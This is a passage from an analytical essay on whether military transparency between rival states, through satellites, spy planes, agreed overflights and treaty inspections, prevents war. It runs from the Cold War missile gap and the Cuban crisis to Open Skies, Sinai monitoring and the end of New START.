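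Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports that as this uncertainty rose from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the probability of a dispute fell from 15.6 to 9.7 per cent, and the expected number of new disputes in a year fell from around 11 to less than 1. The analysis accounted for distance, type of government, rivalry, alliances and shared borders. When Bas and Schub measured uncertainty within regions, the effect was in the same direction but not always statistically significant.

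The direction of this finding is more believable than its size. The first figure is a fall of less than 40% and the second a fall of more than 90%, which suggests that the size depends heavily on the model's setup. The yearly count also compares whole eras, which differed in many ways besides how predictable their wars were.

This result fits Fearon's theory better than it first appears. If neither government has any idea who would win, and both put the odds at even, they agree on the odds and can settle. Shared uncertainty may even help by making both careful.

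Secret alliances are different because only one side knows about them. According to Chicago Policy Review, one model in that earlier study found that mutual optimism raised the likelihood of a dispute from 2.7 to 4.3 per cent. Another model used the sum of the two sides' expected chances of victory, which should be 1 if they agree. As the sum rose from 0.8 to 1.3, the likelihood of a dispute rose only from 2.6 to 3.1 per cent. These effects are modest, but the estimates may be too low because they can't include alliances that are still secret.

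The same distinction applies to uncertainty about outside powers. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) argues that leaders in a crisis must also guess how third parties will respond, and are more likely to fight when the two sides' guesses are inconsistent. So doubt about who will join a war could restrain both sides if they share it, or embolden both if they do not.

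Giving two rivals the same clear picture could therefore remove disagreements that block a settlement, but it could also remove some of the doubt that had kept the stronger side cautious. Losing that doubt need not mean more wars. A government that is sure of winning may threaten a weaker neighbour and get what it wants without fighting, which still counts as a militarized dispute. So a study that counts every dispute may find certainty dangerous when a study that counts only deadly disputes would not.

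Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from how researchers measure uncertainty. In *Information, Power, and War*, Reed (2003) argued that states know least about each other's limits when they are about equally strong, and found more militarized conflict near equality. But states are also about equal when one is overtaking the other, and the declining state may then want a preventive war, however well informed it is. Bas and Schub reject such indirect measures of uncertainty as imprecise.

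In the replication data for *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, Kaplow and Gartzke derive their measures of uncertainty from published estimates of countries' military power. These measures concern information more directly than earlier ones, though a government with good spies may know a great deal that is never published.

### Russia's watched build-up

In January 2022, as Russian forces gathered around Ukraine, Early and Gartzke applied their findings to the crisis in an article for Good Authority. They wrote that Russia could not move so many troops in secret and had not tried to deny the build-up, though it denied that it was preparing to invade. Without surprise, a decisive victory would take a huge and expensive operation, and they thought this might make Putin hesitate. They did not predict peace, however, warning that satellites could show what Russia was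 doing but not why, and that exposure was not always enough to prevent aggression.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February. Writing afterwards for 360info, they replied that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. One attack doesn't disprove the claim that satellites make attacks less likely, but this one casts doubt on their explanation that open observation deters invasions by removing surprise. Russia had its own satellites and knew that the whole world was watching its army. Ukraine had partners with excellent satellites and had put one of its own into orbit that January. If their explanation is right, observation should have had a good chance of deterring this invasion.

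Russia could not invade Ukraine quietly because its army was being observed, but the Russian government took advantage of the publicity by making demands of NATO while the army was on view. This led many observers to think Putin was bluffing, and the images were consistent with either a bluff or an invasion. Once the war began, satellite imagery helped Ukraine find and attack Russian columns, and it made the international reaction faster and larger. In this case, satellites seem to have influenced how the war went more than whether it started.

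The bargaining argument did no better, since it implies that Russia's visible advantage in men and equipment should have led to concessions. Photographs can show tanks, but not how well their crews will fight or how hard the people they attack will resist, and the Russian government badly misjudged both.

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 raises a different doubt about the statistics. Russia used soldiers without insignia, the "little green men", which Early and Gartzke describe as a way of avoiding an overt attack and the losses it would bring. If satellites lead aggressors to use methods like these, which can take territory while killing few people, high-casualty disputes could become rarer without states becoming less aggressive.

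## What followed when spy planes and satellites disproved the bomber and missile gaps?

Declassified documents show that in the 1950s many American officials feared the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States, first in long-range bombers and then in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other in about half an hour. These supposed Soviet leads, called the bomber gap and the missile gap, did not exist. By late 1961, after spy planes and satellites had photographed Soviet weapons, American officials knew that the United States was well ahead. It kept building missiles anyway, and a year later the two countries came close to nuclear war over Cuba.

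### The bomber gap

Foreigners could rarely travel freely in the Soviet Union, so American attachés in Moscow paid close attention to air displays. In July 1955 they counted 28 Bisons, new long-range jet bombers, in three formations. Air Force analysts assumed about twice as many existed. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* suggests that the same ten aircraft, probably all the Soviets had, flew past more than once. Nobody has confirmed this, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

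The display was persuasive because it fitted a calculation the analysts had already made. They worked out the size of the Bison factory from German wartime photographs, assumed it ran two shifts and would speed up with practice, and added a second factory they expected the Soviets to build. This gave about 500 bombers by the early 1960s, also roughly the number they thought the Soviet Union would need to destroy its American targets.

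CIA economists found the mistake by reading the numbers on the bombers' tails. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten.

The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, joint judgements by the American intelligence agencies to which any agency could add a dissenting footnote. The 1956 estimate projected about 220 heavy bombers in Soviet units by mid-1957 and about 800 by mid-1960. In May 1957, the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) put the actual number at 65 to 85. The forecast for 1960 then fell to 400–600 in the 1957 estimate and 100–200 in the 1958 one, according to a comparison by the president's son in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The 1958 forecast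 was about right, as the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bison heavy bombers in all and kept about 100 of the other type, the Bear, in service.

The U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, began crossing the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956. Its first photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that almost 100 Bison bombers already existed, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. Yet forecasts of the Soviet bomber force stayed high for more than a year. Kaplan argues that analysts gave up their forecast of 500 bombers only when they could replace it with one of 500 missiles, which let them keep believing that the Soviet Union wanted a force large enough to cripple the United States.

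### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November, American intelligence agencies estimated, without solid evidence, that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if they hurried.

Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this. But the first Soviet ICBM was so unwieldy that the Soviets deployed it at only one operational site. Fearon's theory implies that American officials should have discounted the boast. They believed it partly because they had watched Soviet missile tests themselves, and partly because some of them stood to gain from it.

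The Air Force gave the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force and gained most from them, since a large Soviet force justified a large American one. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest estimates, which turned out to be the most accurate. Colleagues discounted these figures because the two services had an obvious self-interest, and because the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

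In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the maker of America's Atlas missile, complained to the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that Dulles's staff were hiding Soviet missile tests from him. The CIA had counted six tests, but Lanphier thought a missile needed at least twenty before anyone could rely on it, so six could not be right if the Soviets were about to deploy 100 missiles. His reasoning was sound, but the forecast of 100 missiles was wrong.

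The table compares three estimates, and the Air Force's dissent from the first, with the number of Soviet ICBM launchers that American analysts later concluded had existed. The figures come from Bird and Bird and from the State Department's edition of the September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| | February 1960 estimate | Air Force dissent, February 1960 | June 1961 estimate | September 1961 estimate | Later count |
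|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

Another estimate, in August 1960, had 36 dissenting footnotes. The Air Force expected 700 missiles by mid-1963, Dulles 400, and the Army and Navy 200.

### What the cameras could show

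A U-2 could photograph a place well if someone knew where to send it. In August 1957 one followed a railway line through Kazakhstan and found the ICBM test range. Showing that the Soviets had few missiles was much harder, because that meant photographing everywhere they might have put them. Only 24 U-2 flights brought back photographs of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months because he feared the diplomatic consequences. Analysts who saw no missile sites in the pictures could conclude either that there were none or that the aircraft had missed them. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries.

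On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph Plesetsk and Yur'ya, where they were building ICBM sites. American officials said a weather aircraft had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and in Soviet custody, and Eisenhower accepted responsibility for the flights.

Two weeks later the American, Soviet, British and French leaders met in Paris. Khrushchev demanded an apology, Eisenhower would assure him only that the flights had stopped, and the summit collapsed before the leaders discussed Berlin or a nuclear test ban. It might have achieved little anyway, since the two sides were far apart on Berlin. Soviet radar had tracked U-2s since 1956, so the Soviet leaders learned little from the wreckage, but it was public evidence of the intrusion, which became much harder for Khrushchev to overlook.

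Satellites soon replaced the U-2 over the Soviet Union. Corona, a secret American programme, put cameras into orbit and dropped the film in capsules, which aircraft caught in mid-air. The first successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, although the images were much less sharp. By the summer of 1961, analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had ruled out many suspected sites. They knew what to look for because the real sites closely resembled the launch pads at the test range.

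Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British, told them in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force barely existed but would eventually be large.

In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. The Air Force dissented, maintaining that there were about 50. The agencies' forecast for mid-1963 was very accurate because they could now base it on sites under construction. They declined to forecast further ahead, and suggested that the Soviet leaders might not have decided.

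### Why the American build-up continued

Eisenhower asked an aide what had become of the bomber gap, and learned that it had rested on factories that did not exist. According to Kaplan, this made him more confident in resisting demands to close the missile gap. But he couldn't show Congress his evidence, because the U-2 flights were illegal and secret. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that Congress therefore dismissed the CIA's findings and kept defence spending high. Eisenhower's restraint also had limits, since after Sputnik his government began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes.

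John Kennedy made the missile gap a major issue in his 1960 presidential campaign (*Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, 1981). Within weeks of taking office, his officials found that the gap was in America's favour. Roswell Gilpatric, his deputy secretary of defence, dated the discovery to February or March 1961 in an interview with the broadcaster WGBH. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, embarrassed the White House by telling reporters about it.

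The US government still enlarged its missile programme. The Air Force first wanted several thousand Minuteman ICBMs, then asked for 2,000, and McNamara recommended 1,000, according to *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. By 1964 the United States had more than 800 ICBMs and the Soviet Union about 200.

Fear of a Soviet lead was evidently not the only reason for the build-up. Gilpatric thought that the Air Force was partly competing with the Navy, whose missile submarines were further advanced. The government also wanted weapons that would survive a surprise attack. The September estimate was less reassuring about the future than about the present, because it held that the Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers and might be able to add 100 or more a year from 1963. Missiles take years to build,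 so planners cared more about that forecast than about the few launchers in the photographs.

Muszyński-Sulima argues that Corona's more important effect was to end serious American talk of a preventive strike. In the early 1950s some generals had wanted to attack before the Soviet Union grew too strong. The satellite photographs plausibly calmed this fear, but they also made an attack look more likely to succeed. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a surprise attack on the small Soviet nuclear force. Kennedy questioned his commanders about striking first but did not pursue the idea.

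### Telling Moscow

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told a business audience in Virginia that, even after a surprise attack, the United States could do at least as much damage as the Soviet Union could by striking first. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts. According to Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*, he also said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts. Kennedy had read the speech in advance. Gilpatric later said that it was meant to show Moscow that the United States was ready for a confrontation over Berlin, and to persuade European allies to strengthen their conventional forces. According to a letter from Columbia University in the National Library of Medicine's collection, American officials also gave detailed briefings to NATO governments, including some they knew Soviet agents had penetrated.

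Soviet leaders could have found out earlier. On 25 September, four days after the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop reported in The Washington Post that the Soviet Union had well under 50 ICBMs, which Gilpatric's speech later made official.

There is little evidence that Gilpatric's speech calmed the Berlin crisis. On 17 October, before the speech, Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a settlement, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other in the city a few days after it.

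### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time, later argued that the speech alarmed Soviet leaders, who had always known they were behind, because it showed that the Americans knew it too. Khrushchev had been able to bargain almost as if he had the missiles while Americans believed in the missile gap, but he needed real ones once they stopped believing in it.

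New ICBMs would take years, but the Soviet Union had plenty of shorter-range missiles. The September estimate put the number of launchers for missiles that could reach Europe but not the United States at 250 to 300. Such missiles could hit much of the United States if they were fired from Cuba. In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send enough missiles there for 40 launchers. The Soviet Union had only 38 ICBM launchers that summer, so this would have roughly doubled the number of land-based missiles it could fire at American territory at once.

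The main rival explanation is that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba. The United States had sponsored a failed invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was running a sabotage campaign against Fidel Castro's government. Notes of a Soviet leadership meeting on 21 May 1962 begin with how to help Cuba hold out. On 22 October, as the crisis began, Khrushchev told his colleagues that the aim had been to frighten the United States and restrain it from attacking Cuba. He made the same case in letters to Kennedy, but the private remark is better evidence because he had less reason to make excuses to people who had approved the plan.

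Still, Soviet troops with short-range weapons could have deterred an invasion without threatening Washington. Khrushchev also sent the missiles in secret, although they could not deter an American attack until the Americans knew about them. According to the May notes, he called the plan an offensive policy, and in his memoirs he wrote that the missiles would both protect Cuba and equalise the balance of power. Castro later said he had accepted them mainly to strengthen the Soviet bloc.

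Khrushchev probably had both motives. The danger to Cuba helps explain the timing, and Soviet weakness in ICBMs explains why he chose missiles that could reach American cities. It is harder to show that the exposure of this weakness mattered, and not just the weakness itself. The brief notes from May do not mention Gilpatric, whose speech was by then seven months old. The United States was also adding ICBMs quickly and had recently put missiles in Turkey, so Khrushchev would have had a reason to act even if American officials had kept quiet. Hilsman's argument is plausible, but no known Soviet document confirms it.

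### Did finding the missiles cause the crisis?

John McCone, who had replaced Dulles at the CIA, had predicted Soviet missiles in Cuba in at least a dozen reports since August 1962, according to his memorandum of 17 October in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*. Most analysts disagreed with him. Officials restricted U-2 flights over Cuba in September for fear of losing a plane, and cloud hid the island from a Corona satellite sent to photograph it. On 14 October a U-2 photographed missile sites in the west of the island, and Kennedy learned of them two days later.

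Without those photographs, the confrontation would not have happened that week, but it probably would have happened soon afterwards, because Khrushchev intended to announce the missiles in November and Kennedy had publicly warned in September that he would not accept them. The discovery meant that the crisis came before some of the missiles were ready and before the longer-range ones had arrived.

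It also gave Kennedy six days to think before he told the public. His advisers' first idea was an air strike. Gilpatric recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he and McNamara decided over lunch to work out something less drastic. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which left Khrushchev room to retreat, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, partly in return for concessions that both sides kept secret. Corona's photographs of Eastern Europe also helped by showing only limited military preparations, which Kennedy took as a sign that the Soviets were not getting ready for a major war.

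The photographs also gave an incomplete picture of Soviet forces in Cuba. American officials thought at first that about 10,000 Soviet troops were there, when there were about 40,000. They did not know that these troops had around 100 short-range nuclear warheads, so the advisers who favoured an invasion badly underestimated its risks. The flights were risky too. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot, and another U-2 strayed over Siberia.

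### Counting missiles under a treaty

In March 1963 American analysts judged that the Soviet Union was "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority", but they saw no sign that it was trying to match American numbers (*National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), in the State Department's edition). According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, analysts in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the United States. Satellites now regularly photographed Soviet launchers, but analysts still had to guess how many more the Soviets would build, and this time they guessed too low.

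By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBM launchers, built or under construction, and the United States had 1,054. That May the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year agreement freezing the number of launchers. Each would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", which chiefly meant satellites. Both promised not to interfere with these means or deliberately conceal weapons in ways that would impede them.

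The Soviet government had long resisted foreign inspectors and had rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for agreed overflights. Satellites were easier to accept because they were already overhead and did not require letting anyone into the country. They largely met Coe and Vaynman's requirement that monitoring expose cheating without endangering the state being watched. The wording was vague partly because the American government did not publicly admit until 1978 that it photographed other countries from space.

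The agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. A missile silo takes many months to build and is hard to hide, but satellite photographs cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. The agreement set no limit on warheads, partly for this reason and partly because the United States wanted to keep its lead in fitting several to one missile. Both countries then added thousands of warheads while staying within the launcher limits.

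## Do agreed inspections and overflights calm rivals?

A state usually needs its rival's consent to learn what satellites miss, such as the number of warheads inside a missile. That consent is also informative, because a government that admits foreign observers reduces its chance of surprising its neighbours, and expelling the observers later would warn them.

### From Eisenhower's offer to a treaty

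To reduce the fear of surprise attack, Eisenhower proposed at a Geneva summit in July 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. But *Promoting Peace with Information* (Lindley 2006) notes that Admiral Arthur Radford, the most senior American officer, expected the United States to gain more intelligence than it gave away, because it was already the more open country. Soviet leaders drew the same conclusion and rejected the offer as a plan for espionage. Agreed overflights might well have calmed American fears about Soviet bombers, but they would also have helped American planners locate targets in the Soviet Union.

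President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, partly to test how far Mikhail Gorbachev's new openness went. Both superpowers had satellites by then, but most of their allies had none, and Canada persuaded Bush to include the allies. Soviet negotiators wanted cameras just good enough to reveal large troop movements, while NATO wanted sharper ones because its armies needed more warning to mobilise. The Soviets also resisted flights over the whole of their territory until late 1991, when their state was collapsing.

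Twenty-five states signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992. Russia delayed ratifying it, partly because of the war in Chechnya and partly, Lindley writes, to hide how far its armed forces had decayed. The treaty came into force in January 2002, and 34 countries eventually joined.

Each member had to accept a set number of flights a year and could make up to the same number. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 2 for Portugal. The observing state gave 72 hours' notice before arriving and presented its route at least 24 hours before take-off. The host could object on grounds of air safety but not of military secrecy. Its officials inspected the aircraft and then flew on board, or the host could supply its own aircraft. The cameras could show details no smaller than 30 centimetres, roughly enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The two states shared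 the images, and any other member could buy copies.

A host country could hide a secret weapon in three days, but not an army. Francis Stenger, who helped run the American side of the programme, told Lindley that its purpose was to reveal a country's intentions through the movements of its fleets or armies. He called it "Open Skies not Open Spies". He also said members trusted the pictures more than commercial satellite images because their own people had been on the aircraft.

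Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 observation flights between 2002 and 2020, but the effect of these flights is much harder to establish. Lindley, writing when the treaty was still new, found almost no documented case of a flight changing a government's view of a threat. Some later flights were mainly political gestures. In December 2018, shortly after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near Crimea, the United States and several allies flew over Ukraine to show their support for the country.

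The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia had broken it. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, to 500 kilometres. It had also barred flights from a strip along the border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, and in 2019 it refused a flight over a large military exercise. Most of America's allies shared the complaints but wanted the United States to stay, because they relied on the images more than it did. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass images to Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021, while its troops were gathering around Ukraine. The treaty still operates among the other members, who have much less reason to fear each other.

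### Neighbours and former enemies

Hungary and Romania had a more obvious need for overflights. Both had ruled Transylvania, where a large Hungarian minority lived under Romanian government. In March 1990 almost 20,000 ethnic Hungarians and Romanians fought in the town of Tirgu Mures. Romania proposed mutual flights that July, and Hungary agreed to talk when negotiations on the wider treaty stalled. The two governments settled the main points in three days and signed an agreement in May 1991. Each could fly over the other four times a year, for up to eight hours at a time, on seven days' notice.

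Hungary's negotiator, Marton Krasznai, claimed the flights had "enormous" effects, though he had an interest in saying so. Lindley thinks that four flights a year probably provided the appearance of openness as much as actual openness. That appearance was still useful because both governments wanted to reassure their own citizens and foreign investors. They invited observers from seventeen countries to the demonstration flight, and newspapers covered it favorably. Neither government seems to have been planning an attack, so the flights are better evidence that openness can calm a frightened public than that it can restrain an aggressor.

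Egypt and Israel had fought four wars by the end of 1973, the last beginning with an Egyptian surprise attack across the Suez Canal. Under a September 1975 agreement, Israel withdrew from two mountain passes in the Sinai, the main routes for tanks across the peninsula. From early 1976, up to 200 American civilians watched the passes, using ground sensors that detected vehicles and people on foot. Egypt and Israel each kept its own surveillance station nearby, UN troops patrolled a buffer zone, and the United States regularly photographed the area from the air and gave the results to both sides.

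This system guarded against surprise attack. Tanks would have needed hours to cross the empty desert, so each side could expect to learn of an attack in time to respond and had less reason to strike first. The agreement held, the two countries made peace in 1979, and they have not fought since. But the United States also gave both countries a great deal of aid, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had decided to leave the Soviet camp. The monitors probably made it safer for Israel to give up the passes but did not cause the peace by themselves.

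An earlier UN force in the Sinai had no such success. In May 1967 Egypt told it to leave, and it left. Lindley treats the expulsion as a useful warning that helped identify the aggressor. But Israel attacked first, less than three weeks later, and the expulsion was one of the things that had alarmed it. When either side can expel monitors, doing so may alarm a rival that their presence had calmed.

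### Lindley's test

Lindley examined whether information from international institutions changed what governments and armed groups did. He studied four UN peacekeeping missions and the first five crises handled by the Concert of Europe, a series of meetings at which the great powers tried to manage disputes after the Napoleonic Wars. For each incident, he asked whether the institution had produced new and accurate information, whether anyone had then acted differently, and whether something else, such as pressure from a great power, better explained the change. He called an effect strong only if it would have been hard to achieve without the institution.

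| Case | Supplied information | Calmed unwarranted fears | Helped bargaining or prevented conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe | Moderate | Weak | Moderate to strong |
| Cyprus | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate | Weak |
| Golan Heights | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate | Weak |
| Namibia | Moderate to strong | Moderate to strong | No evidence |
| Cambodia | Moderate | Moderate to strong | No evidence |

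The Concert's best result came from a threat. In late 1814 Prussia wanted Saxony, Russia backed it, and people in Vienna were talking of war. Austria, Britain and France signed a secret alliance on 3 January 1815, and the British foreign secretary revealed it to the tsar the next day. Learning that they would have to fight all three powers frightened Russia and Prussia into settling, and Russia made Prussia back down.

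In Cambodia's 1993 election, some voters believed that the pencils in polling booths contained radio beacons that would reveal their choices. UN radio denied this and other rumours, and about 90 per cent of voters turned out. But these voters had few other sources of news, and the UN mission was ending a civil war rather than a dispute between states. Governments with their own spies and satellites are much harder to persuade.

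The Golan Heights, where Israel and Syria accepted UN observers in 1974, are a more typical case of monitoring between hostile states. Neither army was allowed to enter a buffer zone, and each could keep only 6,000 troops and 75 tanks in the strip next to it. The inspections were designed to be thorough, but both armies kept the inspectors out of some places. Both armies, especially Israel's, could also already see most of what the UN could tell them. According to two of Lindley's sources, 99 per cent of the recorded violations involved shepherds and their sheep.

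The Golan front nevertheless stayed quiet for decades. When Israeli and Syrian troops fought in Lebanon in 1982, Syria reduced its forces on the Golan. Lindley concludes that neither side wanted a war there and that the width of the buffer zone may have mattered more than the reports. The Golan had a long peace with much weaker monitoring than the Sinai, which weakens the case for crediting monitors with the peace in the Sinai.

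In Cyprus, UN soldiers could establish whether one side was repairing a fortification, which the rules allowed, or strengthening it, which they did not. But each side was so suspicious of the other that the soldiers' findings often made no difference. Lindley concludes more generally that outside information calms people only when they are afraid, mistaken, short of other sources and still willing to be persuaded. Few pairs of rival states meet all four conditions.

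### Announcing military exercises

An army preparing to invade looks much like an army on exercise, so European governments tried to make the two easier to tell apart by making exercises predictable. In Helsinki in 1975 they agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead, but inviting observers was voluntary. The stricter Stockholm agreement of 1986 required 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and observers at those with at least 17,000 troops. A state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection, and the host could refuse only if it had already accepted three that year. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, the first such inspection on Soviet soil.

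The Vienna Document, which replaced the Stockholm rules in 1990, added a yearly exchange of information about forces and a way to demand an explanation of unusual military activity. Later versions lowered the threshold for notice to 9,000 troops but exempted exercises called without warning to the troops themselves, and Russia began to hold very large exercises of this kind. Russia could also describe one big exercise as several small ones. In 2017 it declared 12,700 troops for an exercise with Belarus, just under the 13,000 that would have required it to invite observers. NATO governments thought the real number was far higher.

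On 11 February 2022 Ukraine used the procedure to ask Russia what its troops were doing near the border. Russia did not answer within the required 48 hours, and it did not attend the meeting of all participating states that Ukraine then called. Silence alone didn't prove that Russia meant to invade, because it had ignored a similar request in April 2021 and withdrawn some of its troops soon afterwards. Russian officials also said their exercise in Belarus was too small to fall under the rules, while NATO put the Russian force there at about 30,000. Thirteen days after Ukraine's request, part of that force attacked towards Kyiv.

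The rules did provide warning, but by then Western governments had much better evidence from their own intelligence. The rules would have been more useful in the situation they were written for, where neither side wants war but one mistakes the other's exercise for an attack. A government that wants to correct such a mistake has good reason to answer the other side's questions.

### When inspection exposes too much

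Even a government that intends to comply may refuse inspectors, because monitoring that exposes cheating can also expose the government's weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman model this dilemma with two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other might respond by attacking or arming too.

Suppose that B would gain 30 from building a banned weapon undetected and lose 20 if inspectors caught it. B does better by cheating unless the inspectors have at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it. Suppose also that A gets 60 from keeping the agreement and would get 50 from attacking if it had no inspectors in B. Inspectors see B's defences as well as its factories, so every 10 percentage points added to their chance of catching B add 2 to A's gain from attacking. Once that chance passes 50 per cent, A would rather attack. No level of inspection can therefore stop B from cheating without leading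 A to attack, although both sides would prefer an agreement. But if the inspectors could work in a way that added only 1 for every 10 percentage points, A would never do better by attacking, and any level from 60 per cent upwards would work.

In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal cheating and nothing else, however tempting the weapon is. A deal is hardest to reach when the banned activity is small, looks like civilian work, or happens in buildings that hold other secrets.

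Iraq after 1991 was an extreme case of weapons inspections threatening a leader's personal security. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the country's weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam Hussein. He lived in palaces big enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact plotters against him. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at sites linked to his security, and recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the danger to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

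Coe and Vaynman's further claim that full inspection would have avoided the 2003 war is doubtful. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, entered the palaces and found no banned weapons programme, but the United States invaded four months later while the inspectors were asking for more time. Coe and Vaynman's account of why Iraq resisted in the 1990s is much more convincing.

The negotiations between the world wars are a cleaner test, because the same governments dealt with several kinds of weapon. They agreed to limit battleships, which take years to build and could be seen by any spy in a dockyard. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, where civilian and military uses were hard to tell apart and only inspectors could have checked. Britain's navy minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against German attack, and inspections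 might have shown the French how little that promise was worth.

Inspections can sometimes be designed to verify a treaty without exposing other military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors be allowed to go anywhere at any time to verify a ban on medium-range missiles. American officials later realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their factories. The 1987 treaty opened one missile plant on each side to permanent monitoring. At the Soviet plant, inspectors could use a sensor at the gate to check whether a departing missile was banned, without learning the design of the permitted ones.

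Soviet leaders' views changed as well as the sensor. Coe and Vaynman report that Gorbachev's government had decided that its generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The physical secrets were much the same as before, but the leaders were less afraid of revealing them. How much openness a state can tolerate evidently depends partly on what its leaders think the other side will do with the information.

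### Do relations have to improve first?

This supports an old objection to arms control. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals can agree to limit their weapons only when they no longer much need to. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) similarly doubts that hostile governments will limit the capabilities that matter most to them. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement.

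The history of Open Skies fits this objection well. The Soviet Union refused overflights when fear of surprise attack was greatest and accepted them when the Cold War was over. Russia restricted them as relations worsened and had left the treaty by the time it invaded Ukraine. Comparing years with and without overflights would therefore show more peace in the years with them, even if the flights had no effect.

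The Sinai agreement is the best evidence on the other side, since Egypt and Israel accepted monitors less than two years after a major war and more than three years before they made peace. Hungary and Romania reached their agreement just over a year after the violence in Transylvania. An article in War on the Rocks, which looks beyond the American and Russian cases, also finds that arms control is possible in tense periods. Vaynman, in a later book of her own, argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible. A government that had expected its rival to cheat becomes less sure, and takes a chance on an agreement with intensive inspection. On this account, governments use inspection to find out whether a rival has changed, and it would make little sense if both sides already knew.

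Rivals need not be on good terms for monitoring to help, but both governments must want to avoid a war at the time. Monitoring can then keep fear of cheating from breaking a settlement. None of these arrangements has stopped a government that had already decided to attack.

### The end of American and Russian inspections

New START, which came into force in 2011, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and inspect the other's forces up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it, which were covered to hide their design. The two governments also exchanged data twice a year and told each other when they moved missiles or bombers. By early 2023 they had carried out more than 300 inspections and sent about 25,000 notifications.

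Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They never resumed, because Russia refused in August 2022, when it was at war in Ukraine and under Western sanctions. In February 2023 Russia also stopped sharing information, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes, and the United States then withheld its own data. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could any longer check the other's warheads on site.

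The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing its main limits, but the American government wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

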